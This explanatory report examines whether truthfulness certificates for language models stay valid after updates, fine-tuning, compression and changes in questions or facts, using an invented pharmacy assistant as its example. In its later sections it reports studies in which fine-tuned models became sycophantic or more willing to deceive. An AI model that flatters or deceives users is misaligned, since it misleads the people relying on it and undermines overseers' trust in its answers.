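# When a Truthfulness Certificate for an AI Model Survives Updates, Fine-Tuning and New Deployment Settings

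## What a truthfulness certificate claims and what can change under it

A truthfulness certificate is a dated statement by an assessor that a named AI system, working in a stated domain and set-up, makes false claims no more often than a stated rate. These systems are language models, the programs behind chatbots. Each contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program can predict, word by word, what text should come next. This training does not guarantee that the text is true, and people now ask these programs about drug doses, tax and the law, which makes an independent check appealing.

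Unlike most household goods, a language model can change after it is certified. A model that passed its test in March may have been retrained, compressed and given new instructions by June, all under the same name, and the company running it may not have told anyone. Whether the certificate still means anything then depends on exactly what the assessor vouched for and what changed.

The idea of a truthfulness certificate goes back to *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which proposed certification bodies to test a system before release and adjudication bodies to rule on particular statements afterwards. The paper also raised the problem of models changing, noting that a certification scheme needs some way to guarantee that the deployed system is the one the certifier tested.

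### The parts of a certificate

An invented example makes the parts concrete. A pharmacy chain runs a medicines-information assistant for the public. An assessor puts 2,000 test questions to it, pharmacists mark the answers, and they find 60 false ones, or 3%. The assessor then certifies the assistant at no more than 5% false answers. Written out in full, the certificate would contain:

- Domain: questions in English from adults about the doses, interactions and side effects of licensed medicines, sampled from real enquiries.
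- Rule for counting: an answer is false if it contains at least one claim that contradicts the approved product information in force on the test date.
- Refusals: the assessor leaves them out of the count and reports their number separately. The assistant refused none of the 2,000 questions.
- Threshold: 5% of answers.
- Confidence: 95%.
- Certified baseline: the exact weights and configuration that the assessor tested, where "configuration" means everything besides the weights that shapes the answers.
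- Date of the test.

The certified limit of 5% is higher than the 3% found because the 2,000 questions are only a sample. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat certification as a statistical test. The assessor starts by assuming that the true failure rate is at or above the threshold, and issues the certificate only if the results would be very unlikely under that assumption. With 60 false answers in 2,000, an exact calculation puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate at about 3.7%, well below 5%, so the assistant passes. It would have passed with up to 83 false answers.

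The 95% applies to the testing procedure, not to the assistant. If the true rate were 5% or worse, the procedure would wrongly issue a certificate at most one time in twenty. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of models that may decline to answer, reran a complete certification procedure 100 times per model, splitting the data at random each time. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, earned a certificate 53 times, and about 4% of those certificates failed on fresh test data. Three other small models earned between 45 and 55 certificates each, none of which failed. The error guarantee held, but the same model earned a certificate in only about half of the attempts, so a refused certificate is weak evidence that a model is bad.

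Those models also answered few questions, with average coverage (the share of questions answered) between 18% and 23% in that set of runs. A certificate therefore needs a separate line on how refusals are counted. Suppose the medicines assistant had refused 1,000 of the 2,000 questions and given 60 false answers to the rest. Its error rate would be 3% of questions but 6% of answers, and the verdict would depend on which figure the certificate uses. Evans and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a system that makes no statements at all is perfectly truthful.

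The unit of counting matters just as much. If each answer in the example contained ten claims, and each of the 60 false answers contained one false claim, the error rate per claim would be 0.3%, a tenth of the rate per answer. A developer facing a limit per claim could also lower its error rate by padding answers with obvious truths. Evans and colleagues anticipated this and suggested combining several measures. They also worried that an average can hide a few grave errors among many trivial ones (in the example, a wrong remark about a tablet's colour and a tenfold overdose each count once), and proposed either weighting falsehoods by severity or deliberately searching for the worst answers a system can give. A plain rate like the 5% above does neither, but it is easy to check and to compare across versions, which is its main merit here.

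### Factuality, honesty and calibration

The certificate covers factuality, meaning whether the assistant's statements agree with the facts, which is separate from honesty. Evans and colleagues call a system honest if it states only what it believes, and truthful if what it states is true. For example, an assistant that learned an outdated dose limit in training and repeats it is honest but not truthful.

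They considered certifying honesty but decided not to rely on it alone. It is unclear what a language model's beliefs are, and a developer could build a system so opaque that nobody could find out. A system could also satisfy an honesty rule by coming to believe a convenient falsehood. Identifying a model's beliefs still looks hard in more recent research. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) examined probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it treats a statement as true. Across 16 open models, they found that common probing methods gave no reliable signal that carried over from one setting to another, and in some settings did worse than simply asking the model. They offer a better probe, but an assessor would need much more established methods to certify a model as honest.

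A calibrated system is right about 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. This cannot replace factuality. In an example from *Truthful AI*, a system assigns 90% confidence to nine clearly true statements and one clearly false one. It is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who relies on the false statement is badly misled. Factuality cannot replace calibration either, since the medicines assistant could stay under its 5% limit while sounding exactly as sure of its 60 false answers as of the other 1,940.

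The 2021 proposal would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This standard is fairer to developers, but it does not suit a fixed-rate certificate. The AI systems used for comparison improve every year, so an answer that was excusable at certification could become negligent later without any change to the model. A certificate that counts every false answer avoids this problem, though it can still become outdated because medical facts change.

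### Truth and credibility

One objection to certifying truthfulness at all is that no certifier has access to the truth. The pharmacists in the example compare answers with the approved product information, so if that document is wrong, they will pass an answer that repeats the error and fail one that corrects it. On this view, a certifier measures credibility, meaning whether answers satisfy a particular checking process, and a developer who trains a model to pass is training it to satisfy the checkers. If most people, including the checkers, held the same false belief, certification would favor a model that repeated it.

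Evans and colleagues concede that nobody knows everything that is true and that every mechanism anyone could specify would make errors. They propose targeting egregious untruths and leaving room for unorthodox views that a system states with suitable caution. That seems adequate for claims about medicines, where a dated official reference exists and experts mostly agree about what it means, but much less so for claims about the effects of minimum wages. In either case, "false" on a certificate can only mean "judged false by the stated process against the stated reference", and the certificate should name both the process and the reference.

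The distinction matters in practice when assistants answer from documents. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) separates an answer's grounding, meaning that the supplied evidence supports it, from its truth. Under suitable conditions, a certifier can check grounding from the answer and the evidence alone, but checking truth requires something more. An answer can be true without being grounded, and it can be grounded but false, as when an assistant accurately repeats an outdated leaflet. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes formal certificates for AI applications. These have a similar limit, because every certificate depends on human or machine judges whose reliability the proof itself cannot establish.

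Machine judges deserve particular suspicion, because marking thousands of answers by hand is expensive and assessors increasingly give the work to another language model. Feng and colleagues show how to correct for the judge's mistakes. Write TPR for the share of truly bad answers the judge flags, FPR for the share of good answers it flags by mistake, and α for the threshold on the certificate. A system exactly at the threshold will then show an apparent failure rate of

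α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · α

and the assessor has to compare the judge's count with α′, not with α. Suppose an AI judge had marked the medicines assistant, that it never flagged a true answer and that it caught only half of the false ones. The corrected threshold would be 2.5%. Sixty flagged answers in 2,000 would point to about 120 false ones, a rate of 6%, and the assistant should fail.

To estimate TPR and FPR, the assessor needs a smaller set of human-marked answers, and the method tightens the pass mark to allow for uncertainty about both rates. In one of their illustrations, this set has 100 answers. At a 3% error rate, it would contain about three false answers, far too few to distinguish a judge that catches half of all false answers from one that catches 90%.

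### Who issues such certificates

As of October 2026, no recognised body appears to certify a language model's rate of false statements. The nearest scheme is AIUC-1, which a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, on myctrl.tools, reproduces one of the scheme's mandatory controls, which requires vendors to appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations (fluent, invented statements) at least every three months. The control requires testing and reporting but does not set a maximum error rate.

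The scheme's independence is also open to question. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the same company writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Outside firms do take part, such as BSI, the British standards company, which audits operational controls. The founders reply that they would bear the losses if they certified bad agents. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, since a certificate for "the agent" may well not cover what they are using. He contrasts AIUC-1 with ISO 42001, an international standard that does have accredited certifiers but covers how a company manages its AI rather than how the AI behaves.

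Governments have not so far certified AI models for truthfulness. An earlier version of California's SB 813 would have had independent verifiers certify AI models, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The version the governor signed in September 2026, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), instead gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating verifiers of AI risk. It does not require developers to hire a verifier, and it disclaims any state endorsement of a model.

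Vendors sell seals that sound similar. TruthVouch advertises a *Content Certification* that scores individual pieces of AI-written content from 0 to 100, with a badge that lapses if the underlying facts change. Such a seal covers an existing text and gives no information about the next answer the same model will produce.

### The layers of a deployed system

A user who asks the medicines assistant a question reaches the served model, which is whatever actually answers under that name at that moment. It consists of several layers, and different parties control them. The developer trains the model. The host runs it on its computers and may be the developer or a separate cloud company. The deployer, here the pharmacy chain, builds the service, and the user types the question. Contracts vary, but the usual division of control looks like this:

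| Layer | What it is | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has set | Developer; deployer, where the developer offers fine-tuning; anyone with a copy, if the weights are public |
| Number format | How many bits store each weight | Host |
| Decoding settings | The rules for picking the next word from the model's probabilities | Developer and host (defaults); deployer; sometimes the user |
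| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's question | Deployer; developer, in its own products |
| Retrieval | Documents that the system fetches and adds to the question | Deployer; whoever edits the documents |
| Tools | Outside programs the model can call, such as a dose calculator | Deployer; the tool's supplier |
| Filters | Checks that block or rewrite questions and answers | Developer, host or deployer |

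Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand pharmacy conversations. Distillation trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another model's outputs. The new model can be sold as a cheaper version of the original, but it has an entirely separate set of weights. Quantization slightly rounds the weights, and sometimes the model's intermediate values, to store them with fewer bits, so that the same model runs faster and on cheaper machines.

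Decoding turns the model's probabilities into words. Its best-known setting is temperature. At a low temperature the system nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at a higher one it picks less likely words more often. Users can sometimes adjust this setting, and the University of Edinburgh's *AI accuracy* page encourages them to do so. Retrieval augmentation fetches documents, such as current medicine leaflets, and adds them to the model's input before it answers. If a publisher revises a page that the system retrieves, the assistant's answers can change overnight even though nobody at the developer, the host or the pharmacy has changed anything.

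Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, argue for assessing an application across its whole life cycle, from the original training through adaptation to the handling of each query. They explain that this is hard because traditional certification assumes the assessor can inspect the whole product, while the makers of many leading models disclose little or nothing about how they trained them. The pharmacy chain has much the same problem. It may hold the certificate and display it to customers, but it controls only the items in the lower half of the table and often cannot see those in the upper half. If the host switches to a coarser number format to save money, the pharmacy may have no way to notice.

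The certified baseline therefore has to list every layer, including the version of the document collection and the temperature. Where a layer is a file, the assessor can record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, and secure hardware can in principle attest which files are running. If every layer matches, the served model is the certified one. Otherwise, the assessor still has to determine whether the difference affects the answers, which is harder. EU product law makes a similar distinction between an ordinary update and a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment.

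## Mathematical limits on carrying a certificate over to a changed model

When the served model no longer matches the certified baseline, the assessor can always repeat the whole test, but the pharmacists would then have to mark another 2,000 answers. Sometimes mathematics alone can carry the old result over to the changed model. This works only for small changes, and how small depends on how far below its limit the assistant was at the original test.

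### What 60 false answers in 2,000 prove

Suppose the assistant's true rate of false answers is p, and the assessor draws m questions independently. The chance of finding k or fewer false answers is

Bin(k, m, p) = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(m, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the m answers are false. This chance falls as p rises. For 60 false answers in 2,000, it is about 12% if the true rate is 3.5% and about 1% if the true rate is 4%. It passes 5% at a true rate of about 3.7%. Any higher rate would produce a result this good less than one time in twenty, so the assessor rules those rates out. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, named after two statisticians who published it in 1934, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) gives its general form. It requires no knowledge of how the model works.

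The test questions must be drawn at random from real use, because a test built from textbook questions only bounds the error rate on textbook questions. They must also be independent. If the 2,000 questions were 200 questions asked ten times each, the 60 false answers would amount to six errors in 200, the upper limit would be about 5.8%, and the assistant would fail. Finally, the developer must not have seen the questions, since a model can memorise answers to a test it trained on.

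The assessor should also fix the number of questions in advance. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated an auditor who recalculates a Clopper–Pearson bound after every five samples and stops as soon as the bound passes. When the true rate was exactly at the limit, this auditor issued a false certificate 33% of the time instead of 5%. Sequential tests designed for repeated checking avoid this problem but usually need more samples.

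The gap between 3.7% and the certified 5% is 1.3 percentage points, and any increase in the false-answer rate from later changes has to stay within it. A larger original test would widen the gap a little. For example, 600 false answers in 20,000 would lower the upper limit to about 3.2%.

### The disagreement rule

When an updated model gives a false answer, there are two possibilities. It may have given the same answer as the old model, in which case the old model was wrong too, or it may have given a different one. It follows that

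new error rate ≤ old error rate + disagreement rate

where the disagreement rate is the share of questions on which the two models answer differently. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, builds a testing procedure for updates on this inequality. Its attraction is that nobody needs to know which answers are true. The assessor runs both models on recent questions and counts the differences.

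If the old and new medicines assistants disagree on 1% of questions, the new error rate is at most 3.7% + 1% = 4.7%, and the certificate remains valid. If they disagree on 4%, the limit is 7.7%, and the rule no longer supports the certificate.

A limit of 7.7% leaves unproved the claim that the assistant gets at most 5% of its answers wrong, but the claim may still be true. The rule assumes that the old model was right and the new one wrong every time they differ, whereas some changes correct an error and others replace one falsehood with another. If the old model's true error rate was 3% and each question has one right answer, 4% disagreement is compatible with a new rate anywhere from 1% to 7%. The assessor therefore needs more evidence, such as marks for just the answers that differ, a method that *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) also used to reduce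 marking. In Balachandran's experiments, mostly on small classifiers, 56% of harmless updates passed on disagreement alone, and the rule could not show that the other 44% were harmless.

The disagreement rate is also an estimate, with its own chance of error. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, apply the exact binomial bound to it and add the result to the limit on the old model's error. If each limit can fail with probability δ, the sum can fail with probability up to 2δ. To keep 95% confidence in the sum, the assessor might allow each limit a 2.5% chance of failure, which raises the limit on the old error rate from 3.7% to 3.84%. If the assessor then finds 100 disagreements in 10,000 questions (1%), the limit on disagreement is 1.21%. The total is just over 5%, so the certificate does not carry over. With 500 disagreements in 50,000 questions, the total would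 be about 4.9%, and the certificate would carry over. Adding questions takes little work because nobody has to mark the answers.

Bazinet and colleagues also tried the method on two small language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. With the weights stored in 4 bits, the lowest upper bounds on how often the models disagreed with the originals were about 2%, which is too high for a certificate with a margin of only 1.3 points.

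Free-text answers are harder to compare because two answers can make the same claims in different words. A person or program has to decide whether they agree, and may decide wrongly. Balachandran's guarantee does not cover open-ended answers marked by a judge, because it holds only if identical answers to a question always get the same mark. Even an unchanged model can answer the same question differently, because servers process questions in batches and the make-up of a batch slightly affects rounding. When Usama and Qadir re-batched the questions given to two unchanged models, 0.7% and 0.95% of the multiple-choice answers changed. On open-ended chat, re-batching changed the substance of 11–21% of responses. At that level, the disagreement rule could not carry over a chat assistant's certificate even if the assistant had not changed.

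### Weights and output probabilities

Even when an update barely alters a language model's weights, it is hard to guarantee that the update is safe without comparing answers from before and after. The model passes its input through dozens of layers, and each can magnify a disturbance from the one before. A worst-case guarantee has to multiply these effects together. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) points out that the standard bounds on disturbed inputs grow exponentially with the number of layers, and *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) derives similar growth for disturbed weights in a simplified network. If each of 32 layers could double a disturbance, the guarantee would have to allow for growth by a factor of about four billion.

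Related formulas based on the size of the weights are just as uninformative in practice. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Bazinet and colleagues found that one such formula gave an upper limit of about 300 million per cent on the error rate. They then trained a second network whose error they could bound directly, measured how often it disagreed with the first, and obtained a limit of 1.8 per cent for the first network, whose actual test error was 0.5 per cent. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses the same approach, without using the deployed network's weights.

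Changing even a few weights can ruin a real model's performance. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), multiplying one of LLaMA2-13B's 13 billion weights by four reduced its output to nonsense, while changes to some other weights had no noticeable effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that setting a handful of weights to zero in a smaller model, OLMo-1B, made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, 3,663 times worse. However, reordering the units within a layer, together with their connections, changes many weights and leaves every answer the same.

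The probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers are a better guide. The total variation between two models on a question is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. The false answers are one such set, so the chance of a false answer cannot change by more than the total variation. Averaged over questions, this gives

new error rate ≤ old error rate + average total variation

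For a system that picks its words at random according to the model's probabilities, total variation is a better measure than a count of disagreements. Two identical copies may give different answers to the same question, but the total variation between them is zero.

Total variation over whole answers is hard to calculate because nobody can list every possible answer. KL divergence is easier to work with. It is the average, over answers from the old model, of the natural logarithm of the old model's probability for the answer divided by the new model's, measured in nats. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that total variation is at most √(KL/2). *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token (a word or part of a word), so small differences build up over a long answer.

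For the medicines assistant, guaranteeing a change of at most 1.3 points requires a KL divergence below 2 × 0.013², or about 0.00034 nats, for the whole answer. In a 200-token answer, that is less than two millionths of a nat per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the bound already reaches 100%. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a median of 0.108 nats per token in models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits. A divergence bound is therefore valid for long answers but rarely useful.

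At temperature zero, where the system always picks the most likely token, a tiny shift in probability can reverse a near-tie. Felicio proved that the top choice can change only if the total variation at that token is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. For any gap h, this gives

share of changed tokens ≤ share of tokens with a gap below h + 2 · (average total variation) / h

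provided that both models are continuing the same text. If 1% of tokens have a gap below 0.2 and the average total variation is 0.001, at most 2% of tokens change. In 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models, the actual share was much lower than the theorem allows. It was typically close to the average total variation itself, with a median ratio of 1.05.

That regularity could help an assessor spot risky updates, but it is not a guarantee, and Felicio did not test fine-tuning. Usama and Qadir tested it across 256 trained variants and found that the share of changed answers outside the area each update was meant to affect rose with KL divergence (a rank correlation of 0.94). But the averaged form of their proved bound on that share was 100% or more for 53 of the variants.

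Neither KL divergence nor the share of changed tokens distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence on maths problems and changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8 points.

### Several updates in a row

Disagreement adds up across updates. If each update changes at most 1% of answers, then after ten updates the model can differ from the original on up to 10%. The medicines assistant's certificate could remain valid after one such update but not two. After about 100 updates, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. Usama and Qadir prove the same linear growth for changes outside a region that the developer declared before training. The bound is exact if no two updates change the same answer.

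The assessor can avoid much of this by comparing each new version directly with the certified baseline, so that only the net difference counts. The developer must then keep the old model running for as long as the certificate lasts.

Each comparison also uses up some of the permitted chance of error. Usama and Qadir give update t a share of 6/(π²t²), because these shares never add up to more than one, however many updates follow. Out of an allowance of 2.5%, the first update would get 1.52%, the second 0.38% and the tenth 0.015%. Later checks therefore need stronger evidence, though the number of samples required grows only slowly. They need fresh questions too, since results on the old ones may have influenced which update the developer kept.

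Balachandran uses a similar schedule to limit the chance of any false verdict in an endless series of updates. Even if every verdict is correct, small declines can add up to a large one. If each of ten successive models is less than one point worse than the one before, the last could be almost ten points worse than the original.

### When the questions or the facts change

A certificate can also fail while the model stays exactly as it was. Suppose more customers start asking about drug interactions, where the assistant makes most of its errors. If no kind of question becomes more than w times as common as it was in the test, then

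error rate on new questions ≤ w · error rate on old questions

This w is the largest density ratio between the new questions and the old. The assistant can tolerate a w of up to about 1.35, since 1.35 × 3.7% is roughly 5%. If a kind of question never came up before, w is infinite and the rule gives no limit. Total variation still gives one in that case. If 1% of traffic moves to an entirely new topic, the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point.

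Shifting traffic can also make the stated confidence level unreliable. In simulations with two patterns of changing inputs, Balachandran's nominally 95% intervals missed the moving average being tracked 6.4% of the time under one pattern and 15.9% under the other. Restarting the calculation on recent data almost eliminated misses under gradual change and cut them to 6.5% under sudden bursts.

The facts can also change, and the share of questions whose true answer has changed adds to the error limit just as disagreement does. To find out how quickly this happens, *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took five popular factual tests, picked out the questions whose answers can change over time, and searched the web for current answers in July 2025. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

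| Test | Released | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated answers among these | Outdated answers in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | July 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | May 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | July 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | May 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | July 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

Dividing this by each test's age gives a rate of 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points a year. The assistant's spare 1.3 points would last more than a decade at the slowest rate and about seven months at the fastest. These rates are rough and may well be too high. People who checked 105 of the search results judged about 90% of them accurate, so some answers that look outdated are probably search errors. SelfAware also reuses questions from older tests, so dividing by its own age overstates its yearly rate.

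General trivia may also be a poor guide to medicines. The pharmacy's assessor can measure the change without running the model, by counting how many reference answers differ between the old and current product information. The example certificate counts errors against the information in force on the test date, so it stays formally correct after a dose limit changes, even though a customer who needs the current limit may be given the old one.

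All these allowances share the same 1.3 points. If a model update changes 0.5% of answers, 0.5% of traffic moves to a new topic, and revised leaflets change 0.5% of the true answers, the limit rises to 5.2% and the certificate no longer holds, although it would have survived any one of these changes alone.

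## Experiments on fine-tuning and other weight updates

Fine-tuning often changes too many answers for the bounds above to show that a certificate still holds. Researchers can instead measure the effect by testing a model before and after further training. In the best of these experiments, they also train a second copy in the same way on different material. Without that control, they cannot tell whether new errors came from the content of the training material or from the additional training itself.

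### Teaching a model new facts

The pharmacy chain might want to fine-tune its assistant on medicines licensed since the model's original training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects older knowledge in PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on separate questions.

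The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, when the copies had memorised everything, they had done a lot. Test accuracy, in per cent, roughly followed a simple formula:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

where K and U are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. One copy trained only on unknown facts. On questions that the original model had reliably got right, its accuracy was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were missing from the training data, so learning where places are could cause errors about who founded a company.

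Early stopping may not work in every case. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on facts about new people quickly reduced accuracy on facts the model had already learned about other people, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts into the training data only partly helped.

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in three others: Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen 2.5. They trained the smallest of the three on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. A control copy trained only on known facts finished at 95.8%, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce accuracy.

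Ordinary training data contain fewer new facts. When the same team fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, accuracy on well-known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting value. The 2.6-point loss is the relevant one for a certificate, because the assessor certified the starting model. A loss of that size would still be twice the medicines assistant's 1.3-point margin.

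### Why new facts damage old ones

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the information. When a training reply contains a claim that the model cannot recall, training still pushes the model to produce that claim with full confidence, and the model carries the habit of supplying a plausible name or date over to other questions. Such claims are common. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B could not consistently recall about a fifth of the factual claims in a popular set of human-written replies.

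Kaplan and colleagues favour another explanation, interference between stored facts. They taught a model which countries thousands of invented places belong to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but by no more than 4 with a million codes. In a further test with 10,000 places, they mixed pieces of code into the names. Accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented places became more similar to those of real places.

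Their theory treats the model's memory as a matrix W. Each subject x has an internal vector k_x, each possible answer y has a vector u_y, and the model gives the answer with the highest score, u_yᵀ W k_x. Learning that a new subject j has the answer a adds approximately η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ to W, where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. For an old subject h, the score of answer y then changes by

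η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because the model represents the two places similarly. If "Greece" then scores higher than "Italy", the model has lost a fact that the update wasn't meant to change. The risk grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one, and it shrinks if the old answer had a large lead. The theory predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will lose.

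The experiment with codes is evidence against the idea that the model runs out of room, because a million codes also need storing. It is weaker evidence against the first explanation, a habit of guessing. The test used only questions the model could already answer, but a habit of guessing should do most harm on questions it never could answer, and a certificate counts errors on both.

Real facts have more connections to other facts than invented place names do. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four recent models false replacements for true facts, for example that Lyon is the capital of France. They then tested facts up to five links away from the changed one; two facts about the same city, for example, are linked. Of about 139,000 facts that the models had answered correctly beforehand, they answered roughly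 36% wrongly afterwards. Facts with widely referenced answers were the most vulnerable. Similar spelling had little correlation with the errors (0.05), although spelling is only a rough guide to how close two subjects are inside a model. True updates may do less damage than false ones.

### Training for warmth and training on bad examples

An update can make a model less accurate even when it adds no new facts. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 message pairs from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on them, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o. Their final results appear in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions,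 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, rising to 11 when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotion.

The controls make warmth the likely cause. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, error rates changed by anywhere from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. Four of the five warm models also kept their scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so an assessor who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

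Ibrahim and colleagues trace the effect to human writing. People who write warmly also tend to soften bad news and avoid contradicting the reader. A model trained on their text learns these habits together, so strengthening one may strengthen the others. Preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, can have the same effect. If raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them, training rewards agreeing with them even when they are wrong. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering.

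Narrow training on bad examples can also affect unrelated answers. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. They report that the fine-tuned model differed markedly from control models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and was more willing to deceive. The main text does not give the size of the TruthfulQA difference.

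Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide figures for eight open models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 narrow sets of bad examples. They express the change in each kind of misbehaviour as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

Δ = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

For hallucination, the average Δ was 0.73 in Ministral-3-14B, 0.41 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.32 in Qwen3-8B, but near zero in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B. A Δ of 0.32 would raise a 10% hallucination rate to about 39%. Copies trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no overall rise in misbehaviour. Part of Ministral's result may reflect a general loss of ability, since it also lost 6.7 points on ordinary capability tests. Qwen3.8-27B may have shown almost no change only because the training method applied to a limited part of its unusual architecture.

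Gemma-4-31B's hallucination rate hardly changed, but its Δ for deception was 0.43. Its factuality could therefore stay within a certified limit while its honesty got much worse. Llama-3.3-70B also became less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, according to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). Its score on the honesty test MASK fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

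### Editing and deleting single facts

If one dose limit changes, the pharmacy may prefer to correct just that fact. Knowledge editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT make a targeted change to the weights, but they do not erase the old fact. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that both methods work by making the model attend too strongly to the edit, which suppresses the original answer. Switching off selected parts of the model reversed over 80% of the edits used to find those parts, and 70% of edits not used to find them.

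Updating a fact by fine-tuning can similarly leave traces of the old one. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models gave the new answer when asked for the fact but could accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to check them. The medicines assistant might state the new dose limit to one customer and confirm the old one to another who asks, "Is it still eight a day?" A test that only asked the assistant to state the limit would miss the second error.

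The usual tests can also miss side effects. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 successive edits to Qwen2.5-7B by cautious fine-tuning. The MMLU score stayed the same to four decimal places. Anand also measured how strongly the model favoured its remembered answer over one in a supplied document, and the spread of this measure across unedited facts shrank by 36%. An assistant that answers from leaflets needs to weigh documents against memory in this way. In three of five other combinations of model and method, MMLU fell to chance level, even though every edit had succeeded and the standard check on unrelated answers had found no problem.

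Some editing methods do less damage. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that unrelated knowledge largely survived 5,000 edits when updates were stored in a separate memory component. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) taught new facts through short stories and found no loss on MMLU. Given Anand's results, though, an unchanged MMLU score is limited reassurance.

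Unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen information, also damages other knowledge. Su (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, found that this damage weakened with distance from the deleted material but still reached other subject areas.

### Training that makes a model more factual

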